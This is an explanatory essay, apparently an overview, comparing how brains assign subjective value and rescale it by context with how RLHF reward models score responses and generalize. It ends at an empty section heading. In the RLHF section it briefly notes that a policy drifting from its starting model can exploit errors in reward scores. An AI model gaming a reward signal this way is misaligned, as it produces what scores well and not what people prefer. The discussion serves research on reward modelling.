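# Human valuation in the brain and how reward models should generalize

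## How brains assign value and how reward models assign scores

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on human preferences, usually records of which of two responses a person preferred, and then use its scores to train a language model. They use these scores in place of human judgments because it would be impractical to pay people to read every response the language model produces during training.

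People also assign values, and neuroscientists and economists have long studied how they do it. They study subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to a person. It depends on the other options present and on what the person has come to expect, and people can also assign it to things they have never encountered. Comparing reward models with people raises two questions. Do reward models assign scores the way people assign value, or do they rely on surface proxies such as the length of a response? And should they copy people at all?

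### Measuring subjective value

Researchers can't observe subjective value directly, so they infer it, most simply from choices. Somebody who takes an apple over an orange values the apple more, at least right then, but one choice doesn't show how much more. Researchers can estimate that by varying the quantities on offer. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered monkeys two juices in changing amounts, fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices, and calculated the ratio of quantities at which the animal chose each juice equally often. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. A steeper curve means the animal chooses more consistently.

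Researchers can ask people what they would pay for an item, but *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) notes that people consistently overstate the amount when no purchase follows. The usual remedy is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. In the version that *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* describes, each participant had $20 in cash and typed in a bid for every item. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and drew a random price between $0 and $20. If the participant's bid was at least that price, they bought the item at the price drawn. Otherwise, they kept the money.

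Honest bidding is the best strategy under these rules. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth $3 to someone. Bidding $5 instead of $3 changes the outcome only if the price lands between $3 and $5, and then she overpays. Bidding $1 changes it only if the price lands between $1 and $3, and then she misses a bargain. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible.

Ratings are easier to collect, and they work for things a laboratory can't sell, such as an afternoon walk. But a pleasantness rating may measure something other than subjective value. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that in economics, subjective value refers to what a person chooses, whether or not it feels pleasant. Liking and wanting also involve partly different brain circuits, which is why Newton-Fenner and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to studies that used the auction.

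That meta-analysis pooled 24 studies with 731 participants. Each used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, to look for brain regions where the signal rose with the bid. The regions that recurred across studies included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. The other frontal region that researchers most often link to subjective value is the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, summarize the imaging evidence as pointing to a general value signal in vmPFC and to OFC signals that depend more on an option's particular features.

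Electrodes record brain activity in finer detail than fMRI. In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, 46 of 122 neurons recorded in the vmPFC of two monkeys changed their firing rate with the value of an offer. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (Shih, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 20 epilepsy patients bid on snacks while electrodes already in their brains recorded the combined activity of nearby neurons. Only about 30% of recording sites carried a significant value signal, and those sites were scattered through each region.

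A brain signal can rise with value without choice depending on it. Ballesta and colleagues passed a very weak current through monkey OFC while the animal viewed the second of two offers, when it could compare them. Its choices became less consistent, but the relative value of the two juices did not change, so the current seems to have disrupted the comparison rather than the values themselves. By contrast, in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the medial part of OFC in rats and saw no change in how the animals chose between goods. The two studies used different species and methods, and the region's role in choice remains open.

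Measures of value do not always agree. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, scanned 30 people looking at four kinds of goods. Afterwards, the same people bid on snacks, chose between consumer goods, rated daily activities, and answered survey questions about what they would pay for environmental proposals. Values for the snacks, consumer goods and activities tracked activity in vmPFC, the ventral striatum or both, but values for the environmental proposals did not track activity in either region. Yet the survey answers were stable when the questions were repeated, and they correlated with bids and choices that 15 people made over the same proposals. The main comparison used a different method for each kind of good, so the experiment can't show whether the goods or the survey format caused the difference.

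### From preferences to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its basic form in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

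A reward model usually begins as a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers replace the last layer, which outputs those predictions, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The network takes in a prompt and a response, and by the final token it has condensed them into a list of numbers (4,096 in Mistral 7B, for example). The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Anything the network represents about a response, such as whether it is true or how long it is, can therefore affect the score.

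People create training data for reward models by comparing pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The dataset records which answer the user preferred, but it has no correct score for either.

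Getting from such records to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If they are 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

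Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. When the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and the less probable choice produces the larger correction.

The Bradley-Terry curve has nearly the same shape as the one that Ballesta and colleagues fitted to monkeys' juice choices, and both turn noisy choices into estimates of an underlying value. But the monkey's curve describes one animal choosing between two juices, while a reward model is typically trained on the pooled choices of many people over many thousands of texts.

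Once trained, the reward model is used to train the language model, which in this role is called the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from the starting model, because a policy that drifts can exploit errors in the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty.

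In the formula, the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction, so two reward models that rank all responses the same way can still train quite different chatbots. Suppose β is 1 and only two responses are possible, equally likely at the start. With scores of 2 and 1, the trained policy gives the better response 73% of the time. With scores of 5 and 1, it does so 98% of the time.

Developers sometimes prompt a language model to grade or compare responses in text instead of using a separate reward model. This judge model often sees both responses together, with instructions such as to ignore length, and writes a verdict. A standard reward model scores each response by itself, so the competing response cannot affect the score. Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse than reward models on tests of predicting preferences. Developers nevertheless use judges in training. In *MatrixReward*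 (2026), an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward by applying criteria written for each prompt. The distinction between judges and reward models is also becoming less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that its developers trained to apply written criteria reliably before using it to train a policy.

### Generalization, and three senses of "approximate"

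A reward model generalizes if it gives sensible scores to prompts, responses and comparisons unlike those in its training data. It has to do this constantly, because users ask new questions and the policy writes responses that no annotator has read, and more of them as training changes it. A comparison can also be new when both kinds of response are familiar. For example, the training data may contain many blunt correct answers and many courteous refusals but no comparisons between the two.

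Scoring such cases the way people do could mean three things. A reward model could make the same choices as people, giving the higher score to the response they prefer in every pair that somebody has checked. It could compute the same function, so that its scores depend on the features of a response and on the context as a person's valuation does, in unchecked cases too. Or it could have similar internal signals, with activity inside the network that corresponds to activity in, say, vmPFC. These senses loosely follow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI.

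The question about the South African president shows how these senses differ. One scorer could check whether the response names the right person, while another could count words. Both give the answer about Ramaphosa the higher score, and both match the human label on every pair in which the correct answer is also the longer one. But they rank the bare reply "Cyril Ramaphosa" and a courteous paragraph about President Zuma differently, because they compute different functions. The word counter also has no internal signal that anyone would compare to a brain region.

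Two systems can compute the same function using different internal signals. For example, one program could store the scores r_A and r_B, subtract r_B from r_A, and apply the logistic function to the difference. Another could store e^r_A and e^r_B and divide the first by their sum. Both programs would give the same probability that A is preferred to B for every pair.

Something like the word-counter problem occurs between people. Vaidya and Fellows describe patients with damage to vmPFC and OFC whose valuations were as reliable as other people's but drew on different information. When judging political candidates, the patients gave less weight than other people did to how competent a candidate looked but about the same weight to attractiveness, a difference that checking reliability alone would not have revealed.

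Real reward models show the gap too. Christian and Kirk (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token reply to questions about values. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues later trained matched pairs of reward models and traced the difference to the underlying language models. In their runs, the difference shrank as training went on, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to bring the Gemma and Llama versions close together. One-word replies are informative about generalization because they are presumably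 rare in preference data. The two original models had similar results on a standard benchmark, which had not revealed the difference.

Matching people's choices is thus the easiest sense to test, but it tells us the least about how a reward model will score something new. The distinction also matters for design, because a developer could want a reward model to match people's choices without wanting it to copy the function that produces them, especially where that function makes people inconsistent. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes training AI models on brain activity itself, because neural signals could contain more about human values than preference ratings do. It lists vmPFC and OFC among the promising sources. Neural signals may contain more, but a model trained on vmPFC activity in the experiment of Khaw and colleagues would have learned how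 much people valued the snacks and nothing about how much they valued the environmental proposals.

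## Normalization in human valuation

How much people value an option depends partly on the other options around it. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of someone who orders chocolate ice cream from a cart that normally sells only chocolate and vanilla, then notices that it now has pistachio, which she likes even more. Her chocolate hasn't changed, but she is less pleased with it. The usual explanation for this context effect is normalization, in which the brain rescales each option's value by the values of the other options in its context. The context can be the menu in front of her or the options she has come across recently.

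If people normalize values, a reward model would have to rescale them in the same way to compute the same function. Researchers have mostly debated two rules for how people normalize.

### Two rules for rescaling value

Divisive normalization divides an option's value by a constant plus the weighted sum of the values in its context:

normalized value of option i = V_i / (σ + w_1·V_1 + w_2·V_2 + … + w_n·V_n)

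Here V_i is the option's value before rescaling, and n is the number of options in the context, including option i. The weights set how much each option counts, and the constant σ sets how large the values must be before the division has much effect. In the simplest version, σ is 0 and every weight is 1, so an option's normalized value is its share of the total.

Range normalization uses only the lowest and highest values in the context:

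normalized value of option i = (V_i − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

The worst option gets 0, the best gets 1, and anything else falls in between in proportion.

The two rules often predict the same choices, but *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports an experiment in which their predictions differ. Participants learned about symbols that paid points, and each symbol always appeared with the same one or two others. The table gives the average payoffs in the four contexts and the values each rule assigns, with the divisive rule in its simplest form.

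| Average payoffs in the context | Divisive rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 50 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0, 1 |
| 14, 86 | 0.14, 0.86 | 0, 1 |
| 14, 32, 50 | 0.15, 0.33, 0.52 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 14, 50, 86 | 0.09, 0.33, 0.57 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

Under the divisive rule, a symbol that pays 50 has a value of 50/64, or 0.78, when the only other symbol pays 14. Adding a symbol that pays 32 raises the total to 96 and lowers that value to 0.52. Under the range rule, the value is 1 in both contexts, because 32 lies between 14 and 50 and doesn't change the range. More generally, the divisive rule lowers an option's value whenever another option with a positive payoff is added, while the range rule responds only to a new lowest or highest payoff.

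Suppose someone learns all four contexts and then has to choose between the 50 from the first pair and the 86 from the last triple. Under the divisive rule, she should prefer the 50, because its value is 0.78 and the 86's is 0.57. Under the range rule, she should be indifferent. If she had remembered the averages, she would take the 86.

### Why the brain might rescale at all

The usual argument for normalization starts from a physical limit. The brain has a finite number of neurons, and each can fire only within a limited range, as Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018) point out in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 50 times a second and has to represent everything from a peanut to a $500,000 house on one fixed scale. A one-dollar difference would then change its firing by 0.0001 spikes per second, which no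 other neuron could detect amid the noise. If it used the same range for snacks worth between $0 and $10, a one-dollar difference would change its firing by five spikes per second.

Efficient coding is the idea that a system with limited capacity should devote that capacity to the differences it is likely to encounter. Neuroscientists developed the idea for the senses, where divisive normalization describes how neurons from the retina to the cortex respond, and later applied it to value.

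Efficient coding gives a reason to rescale values, but the rule it supports depends on what we assume the brain is economizing on. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* derives context effects from the biophysical limits of neurons and arrives at the range rule. Glimcher (2022) starts from neurons' energy use and argues that divisive normalization comes close to maximizing the information conveyed per spike.

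Zimmermann and colleagues tested the general idea on two monkeys that chose between juices. Some blocks of trials had a narrow spread of juice amounts and others had a wide spread with the same average. Both kinds of block included the same test choices. The monkeys made these choices more consistently in the narrow blocks, as efficient coding predicts, since a narrow spread leaves more of the firing range for each drop. The quantities at which they were indifferent between the two juices did not change. A divisive model in which a slow circuit tracks recent rewards reproduced the effect. But the range rule also spreads values further apart when the range is narrow, so the result supports rescaling without favoring the divisive version.

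Human brain imaging also provides some evidence. *Neural processes mediating contextual influences on human choice behaviour* links how people's choices change with context to adaptation in a part of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons. It reports no such link for the ventral striatum, even though activity there rises with how much people bid and has adapted to context in other studies.

### The transfer test

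Bavard and Palminteri ran eight online experiments with 500 people in total. Three of them, with 150 people, used the four contexts in the table. In the learning phase, participants saw each pair or triple of symbols 45 times and clicked on one symbol each time. In the basic version, they then saw the payoff of every symbol in the set. Each symbol's payoff varied slightly around its average, and participants earned real money for their points.

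In the transfer test that followed, participants saw all 45 possible pairs of the ten symbols, four times each, and chose one symbol each time without learning the results. Of those pairs, 37 combined symbols from different contexts, so people had to rely on whatever value they had stored for each symbol. Because every choice in this phase was between two symbols, if people chose a symbol from a triple less often than an equally good symbol from a pair, the difference had to come from how they learned its value.

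In the first experiment, participants chose the 86-point symbol from the triple more often than the one from the pair, the opposite of what the divisive rule predicts. The difference between the 50-point symbols was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Participants also rated each symbol from 0 to 100, and choices simulated from those ratings ranked the symbols almost exactly as their real choices did. Again, the ratings depended on whether a symbol was the worst, middle or best of its set, not on how many symbols the set contained.

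The results also rule out the possibility that participants simply remembered each symbol's average reward. As both normalization rules predict, participants chose the 50-point symbol in the wide triple significantly less often than the 50-point symbols that were best in their own contexts.

Bavard and Palminteri fitted each rule to the learning phase and then used it to predict the transfer choices. They scored the predictions by log-likelihood, where numbers closer to zero are better. The average was −117 for the range rule, −143 for the divisive rule and −275 for unscaled values. Guessing at random on 180 two-way choices would score about −125, so on average the range rule did only a little better than guessing and the divisive rule did worse. Some of this may be due to noise, because the models carried over each person's consistency from the learning phase, when choices were easier. More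 flexible versions of the divisive rule, with fitted constants and weights, also failed to reproduce the choices.

So the range rule did best, but some of its predictions were wrong. It predicts that people value the best symbol in every context equally, but they chose the 86-point symbols more often than the 50-point symbols that were the best in their context. It predicts that the number of options has no effect, but across the three experiments the best symbols from triples did slightly better than those from pairs. It also predicts that the middle symbol of a triple is valued halfway between the other two, but people chose it barely more often than the worst one.

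Bavard and Palminteri addressed the problem with middle symbols by raising the normalized value to a power, fitted separately for each person. The average power was about 3, which turns a middle value of 0.5 into 0.13. The change improved the score to −98, but a fitted power only describes the pattern and doesn't explain it. One obvious explanation was that people had ignored the middle symbols, which they chose on only about 7% of learning trials, but adding a few trials on which participants had to click on each symbol made no detectable difference.

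Two more experiments, with 200 people, used a stronger intervention. The best symbol in some triples was visible but unavailable on half or three-quarters of the learning trials. Participants then picked the middle symbol on 48% or 67% of trials, respectively, and in the transfer test they valued it much more highly, close to the value the plain range rule predicts. So the value people store for an option depends on whether they have been choosing it, as well as on its reward and the options it appeared with.

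In these experiments, people learned payoffs by trial and error, in sets of two or three options. Bavard and Palminteri accept that the divisive rule might still describe choices between options whose value people can see or read about, such as snacks. Most of the evidence for the rule comes from choices like that.

### The case for the divisive rule

*Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013) reports the best-known evidence, an experiment in which humans and monkeys chose among three options. If three snacks are worth 10, 8 and 1 to someone, the best two have 0.53 and 0.42 of the total value, a gap of 0.11. If the third snack is worth 7 instead, those shares fall to 0.40 and 0.32, and the gap shrinks to 0.08. Provided the brain's comparison is equally noisy in both cases, the person should confuse the best two snacks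 more often when the third is worth 7. The paper reports this pattern in both species, which chose the best option over the second best less reliably when the third option was better.

The range rule predicts the reverse. If the third snack is worth 1, the top two are rescaled to 1 and 0.78. If it is worth 7, they are rescaled to 1 and 0.33, so the choice between them should become easier.

Recordings from single neurons agree with the 2013 result. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) recorded from 101 neurons in the medial OFC of two monkeys while the animals chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a 50% chance of another amount. When the options appeared, 28% of the neurons fired more as one option improved and less as the other did. For these signals, a divisive formula fitted better than a range formula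 or a simple difference between values, and it explained about 40% of the variation in average firing. It fitted poorly on trials where only one option could pay out. This suggests that these neurons normalize when there is a real alternative to compare with, and that normalization is not a fixed property of the cells.

Choices between described options also provide behavioral evidence. Shoppers tend to choose a product more often when the menu includes a decoy, an option clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than its rival. One explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of some attribute, such as price. *A Test of Attribute Normalization via a Double Decoy Effect* (Daviet and Webb, 2019) added a second decoy inside the existing range, which should make no difference if people weight attributes by their range. On average, the second decoy reduced the share of people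 who chose the product that the first decoy was meant to favor. This counts against the range rule in a setting quite unlike the one where the rule had done well.

### A failed replication

The human half of the 2013 result has not held up well. In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* (2020), Gluth, Kern and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 people, who bid on snacks and then chose among three at a time. The value of the third snack had no detectable effect on how well people chose between the other two. In one of the analyses that Louie asked for, participants picked the better of the top two 70.3% of the time when the third snack was valuable and 70.4% when it wasn't. A second experiment, with 37 people and an eye tracker, also found no effect, and its data were 158 times more probable without an effect than with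 one.

Gluth and colleagues also found a flaw that could have produced the original result. The 2013 analysis divided the third option's value by the average value of the top two. Suppose the third option is worth 1. If the ratio is 0.8, the other two add up to 2.5, and since both are worth more than 1, they can differ by at most 0.5. If the ratio is 0.4, they add up to 5 and can differ by up to 3. The top two therefore tend to be closer in value when the ratio is high, which makes the choice harder, and people make more mistakes on hard choices whatever the third option is worth. When the researchers simulated people who did not normalize, a simple comparison of high and low ratios gave a significant effect 27% of the time. The same comparison using the third option's raw value gave one about 2% of the time.

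Two of the three original authors disputed the conclusion in print that same year, and the replication does not affect the monkey results. In their commentary *How does value distract?*, Summerfield and Dumbalska note that Gluth and colleagues did find slower responses when the third option was valuable, and that their eye-tracking data suggest this is because valuable distractors hold people's attention for longer. But the monkeys responded about ten times faster than the people and showed a larger effect, so lingering attention is unlikely to explain their choices.

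Later work suggests that a third option can either help or harm the choice between the other two. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports both helpful effects and harmful effects of the kind the divisive rule predicts in data from three sites. In *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, the harmful effect weakened when researchers stimulated part of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain. If both effects exist, an experiment may show either one, or neither, depending on the options it uses.

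### When does the distortion happen?

A third option could distort values during choice, because it is available, or earlier, while people are learning what the options are worth. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) separated these two possibilities. In each short block, participants learned the values of three colored coins by seeing clouds of dots. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 dots, the second best was worth 5 fewer, and the worst was worth either 18 or 40. Participants estimated each coin's value, then made repeated choices, sometimes among all three coins and sometimes between two.

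Thirty people did this in a laboratory and 68 online. They chose between the two good coins the same way whether or not the worst coin was also an option. The distortion was already present in their estimates, since they gave both good coins lower values in blocks where the worst coin was worth 40.

The divisive rule predicts lower estimates. With coins worth 55 and 50, raising the third from 18 to 40 cuts their shares from 0.45 and 0.41 to 0.38 and 0.34. The range rule given above would leave the best coin at 1. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested a different form, which divides by the range without first subtracting the lowest value and would raise both good coins' values. But the divisive rule also predicts a smaller gap between the two good coins, and although the gap shrank slightly on average, it grew for a large portion of participants. They concluded that neither rule was adequate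 and proposed that people build up values through a series of noisy comparisons between two options at a time. This process lowers the good coins' values when the third coin is better, and chance differences in the comparisons can make the gap larger for one person and smaller for another.

The finding about timing may matter more for reward models than the choice of rule, because a standard reward model scores each response without comparing it to others. If human values also stay fixed during choice but get distorted during learning, a similar effect in a reward model would most likely come from its training.

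### Neurons that ignore the menu

Some of the best-studied value neurons, in monkey OFC, encode the value of an option in the same way whatever the alternative is. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026) calls this menu invariance. For example, if such a neuron fires 20 times a second for three drops of juice, it fires at that rate whether the other offer is one drop or six.

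A practical advantage of menu invariance is that it can guarantee transitive choices. If each option has the same value on every menu and the animal always picks the option with the highest value, an animal that prefers grape juice to apple juice and apple juice to water will also prefer grape juice to water. When values change with the menu, its choices may not be transitive.

These neurons are evidence against any theory in which OFC divides each value by the sum of what is currently on offer. They count less strongly against normalization over a longer period. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the responses of OFC neurons don't depend on the current alternatives but adapt to the range or variance of recent rewards. The same three drops might produce 20 spikes in a block where offers are small and 10 in a block where they are large. This fits the results from people, whose stored values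 reflected the context in which they had learned and stayed distorted after the options changed.

It fits the recordings by Yamada and colleagues less easily. In their experiment the certain option stayed the same throughout a block, so recent history could explain why some neurons responded to it. But others fired less on trials when the risky option was better, which looks like an effect of the menu. They recorded only from medial OFC, and neurons there may work differently from those that Battista and colleagues describe.

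### Reaching a goal as a reward in itself

Molinaro and Collins question whether people rescale values at all. In their account, people register what an option pays and also get some satisfaction from having picked the best one available. The value of an outcome is a mixture of the two:

value = ω · (goal reached) + (1 − ω) · (payoff)

"Goal reached" is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much reaching the goal counts. They call the satisfaction of reaching the goal an intrinsic reward because the person generates it.

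In the four contexts in the table, this simple formula reproduces two patterns that the plain range rule misses: people prefer the 86s to the best 50s, and they have a low opinion of middle symbols. Suppose ω is 0.5 and 100 points count as a payoff of 1. An 86-point symbol that is best in its context is then worth 0.5 + 0.43, or 0.93, and a 50-point symbol that is best is worth 0.75. A 50-point symbol in the middle of a triple is worth only 0.25, which is closer to the worst symbol's 0.07 than to the best 50-point symbol's 0.75. Molinaro and Collins showed this by simulation because they did not yet have the data from that experiment.

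Molinaro and Collins had three older datasets, with 935 people in total. Their model did better in two of them, and the range rule did slightly better in the third. The two accounts make similar predictions in most experiments, so Molinaro and Collins designed a new experiment in which the predictions would differ.

Fifty participants learned about two sets of three symbols. The symbols in each set gave average rewards of 14, 50 and 86, so both sets had the same range. Participants sometimes chose among all three symbols in a set and sometimes between two. In choices between two, the first set's middle symbol was paired only with the lowest symbol, so it was often the best option available. The second set's middle symbol was paired only with the highest, so it was never the best option.

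When participants later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the one from the first set 76% of the time. They also rated it at about 56 points on average and the other at 39. The range rule predicts no preference if the context is the whole set. A second sample of 55 people gave the same results.

The range rule would also predict this preference if people treated each pairing as its own context. The first middle symbol would then get a 1 whenever it was paired with the 14, and the second would get a 0 whenever it was paired with the 86. Molinaro and Collins tried to rule out this explanation by testing another 50 people with the unavailable symbol and its payoff kept on the screen. The preference remained, which makes the explanation less plausible. But nobody can directly observe what a participant counts as the context, and Molinaro and Collins allow that people might both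 rescale values and enjoy reaching goals.

If limited firing ranges cause context effects, everyone should show them regardless of their goal, but if goals cause them, the effects should change when the goal does.

### Better choices within a context, worse ones across contexts

Context-dependent values have a clear benefit, whichever mechanism produces them. In the largest dataset that Molinaro and Collins reanalyzed, 800 people learned about four pairs of symbols. The prize was 10 points in two pairs and 1 point in the other two. In each pair, one symbol gave the prize 75% of the time and the other 25%, so the symbols averaged 7.5 and 2.5 points in the 10-point pairs and 0.75 and 0.25 points in the 1-point pairs.

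People picked the better symbol 71% of the time when the stakes were high and 67% when the stakes were a tenth as large. Accuracy would drop much more for a learner who knew the true averages, didn't rescale them, and chose by a logistic function of the difference between them, as in the Bradley-Terry model. At the noise level that gives 71% on a difference of 5 points, this learner would get only about 52% on a difference of 0.5. Under the range rule, both prizes count as 1, so the two kinds of pair are equally easy.

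Rescaling leads to bad choices when the experimenters mix the pairs. In one combination, people chose between the worse symbol from a high-stakes pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a low-stakes pair, worth 0.75. They chose the 2.5-point symbol only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The range rule explains this because it values the 2.5-point symbol at 0.25 and the other at 0.75, so the worse one looks three times as good. A person who had rescaled completely and remembered perfectly would almost always get this choice wrong, so 42% suggests that people rescale only in part, or that some do and others don't.

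Participants did better than chance on the transfer test as a whole, so inattention doesn't explain the distortion. The distortion was stronger in the conditions that made it easiest to tell which symbol was best in each context, where participants had less need to remember what that symbol was worth. Molinaro and Collins estimated a higher weight on reaching the goal for participants who saw the payoffs of both symbols while learning (0.60) than for those who saw only the payoff of the symbol they chose (0.53). The weight was also higher when participants practiced one pair at a time than when the pairs were mixed together.

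People can reduce the effect of context on their valuations to some extent. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which participants occasionally reported either how they felt about a symbol or how many points they expected from it. Those who reported points later showed weaker context effects. In another experiment, people relied less on relative value after facing choices between options from different contexts. But as Bavard and Palminteri note, people's values were not fully independent of context in either experiment.

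## Whether reward models and their training normalize

A standard reward model cannot normalize over a menu, because it scores each response separately and the other responses don't affect the score. In this respect it is more like the menu-invariant neurons in monkey OFC than like the people who valued a 50-point symbol less after learning about it alongside an 86-point one.

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The standard extension to longer menus raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these values across the menu. If a third response, C, also scores 1, the probabilities are 0.58 for A and 0.21 each for B and C. Adding C makes people less likely to choose A, but they are still 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B.

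Divisive normalization gives a different answer. In its simplest version, with the scores treated as values, each value is divided by the total for the menu. With only A and B on the menu, their normalized values are 0.67 and 0.33. Adding C raises the total from 3 to 4, which lowers those values to 0.50 and 0.25, so the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.25. If choices are noisy enough that people prefer A to B 73% of the time when the gap is 0.33, they prefer it 68% of the time when the gap is 0.25. No model that scores each response separately can reproduce that drop.

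Scores do depend on the prompt, but this is different from depending on the competing replies. "Cyril Ramaphosa" is a good reply to a question about South Africa's president and a bad reply to a request for a poem because the task is different. Language models' own preferences also vary with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that their rankings of 15 countries on six traits shifted with the deployment context, meaning the kind of work the model is doing when asked. A reward model built on a language model might inherit such shifts, but they wouldn't show that it normalizes. The distinction is harder to draw when the prompt itself lists options, as when a user names three restaurants and asks which to book, because the alternatives are then part of the input.

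### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The constant ratio of 2.7 to 1 is an example of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's preferences over text violate it. In their example, a program guesses a person's favorite pet. Half of people love dogs and choose the answer "dog", and the other half love cats and choose "cat". If "feline" is added as a third answer, a model that assumes IIA and gives all three answers equal scores predicts that a third of people will choose each one. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so the real split should be about a half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline". Such near-duplicates are common in text because people can reword almost any answer.

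This causes trouble when annotators choose from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and every menu contains two responses of the more popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two responses they like equally, so the choice rates are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the less popular kind highest, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the menus had contained one response of each kind, the same annotators would have split 60 to 40, and the more popular kind would have scored higher by 0.41.

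Xu and colleagues produced this failure in a real reward model. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and it chose one of its own answers about 70% of the time. When each of the 800 training menus had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of new pairs. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model picked the preferred response in fewer than 50% of new pairs, which is worse than guessing. The experiment is limited because it used a single question and simulated annotators, but the arithmetic above depends on neither.

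Both reward models gave each response a fixed score, but the menus used in training affected those scores. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos found something similar in people, whose values stayed the same during choice but had been distorted during learning. In the reward models, the error instead comes from a fitting rule that incorrectly estimates the annotators' values from their choices, and the values themselves may be undistorted.

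Developers mostly avoid the problem by collecting comparisons in pairs, and Xu and colleagues accept that the usual procedure works reasonably well. But some methods skip the reward model and treat the policy's probability of writing a response as a measure of that response's reward, and these can fail even with pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer a long answer that has 100. To match the 60–40 split in every pair, the policy must make each wording of the short answer 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the long one. The total weight is then 15 for the short answer and 100 for the long one, so the policy gives the short answer only 13% of the time, even though most people prefer it. Long answers have more possible wordings, so such a method could favor length even if no annotator did.

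Human choices also violate IIA when a decoy is added, meaning an option that resembles another but is worse than it. The decoy adds votes to the option it resembles, whereas "feline" takes votes from "cat". *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows how this could happen if people rank the options on each attribute and add up the ranks. If the decoy beats the competing option on one attribute, the competing option drops a place in that ranking, which can be enough to reverse the overall order. A reward model with fixed scores produces neither effect.

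### Judges that see several items

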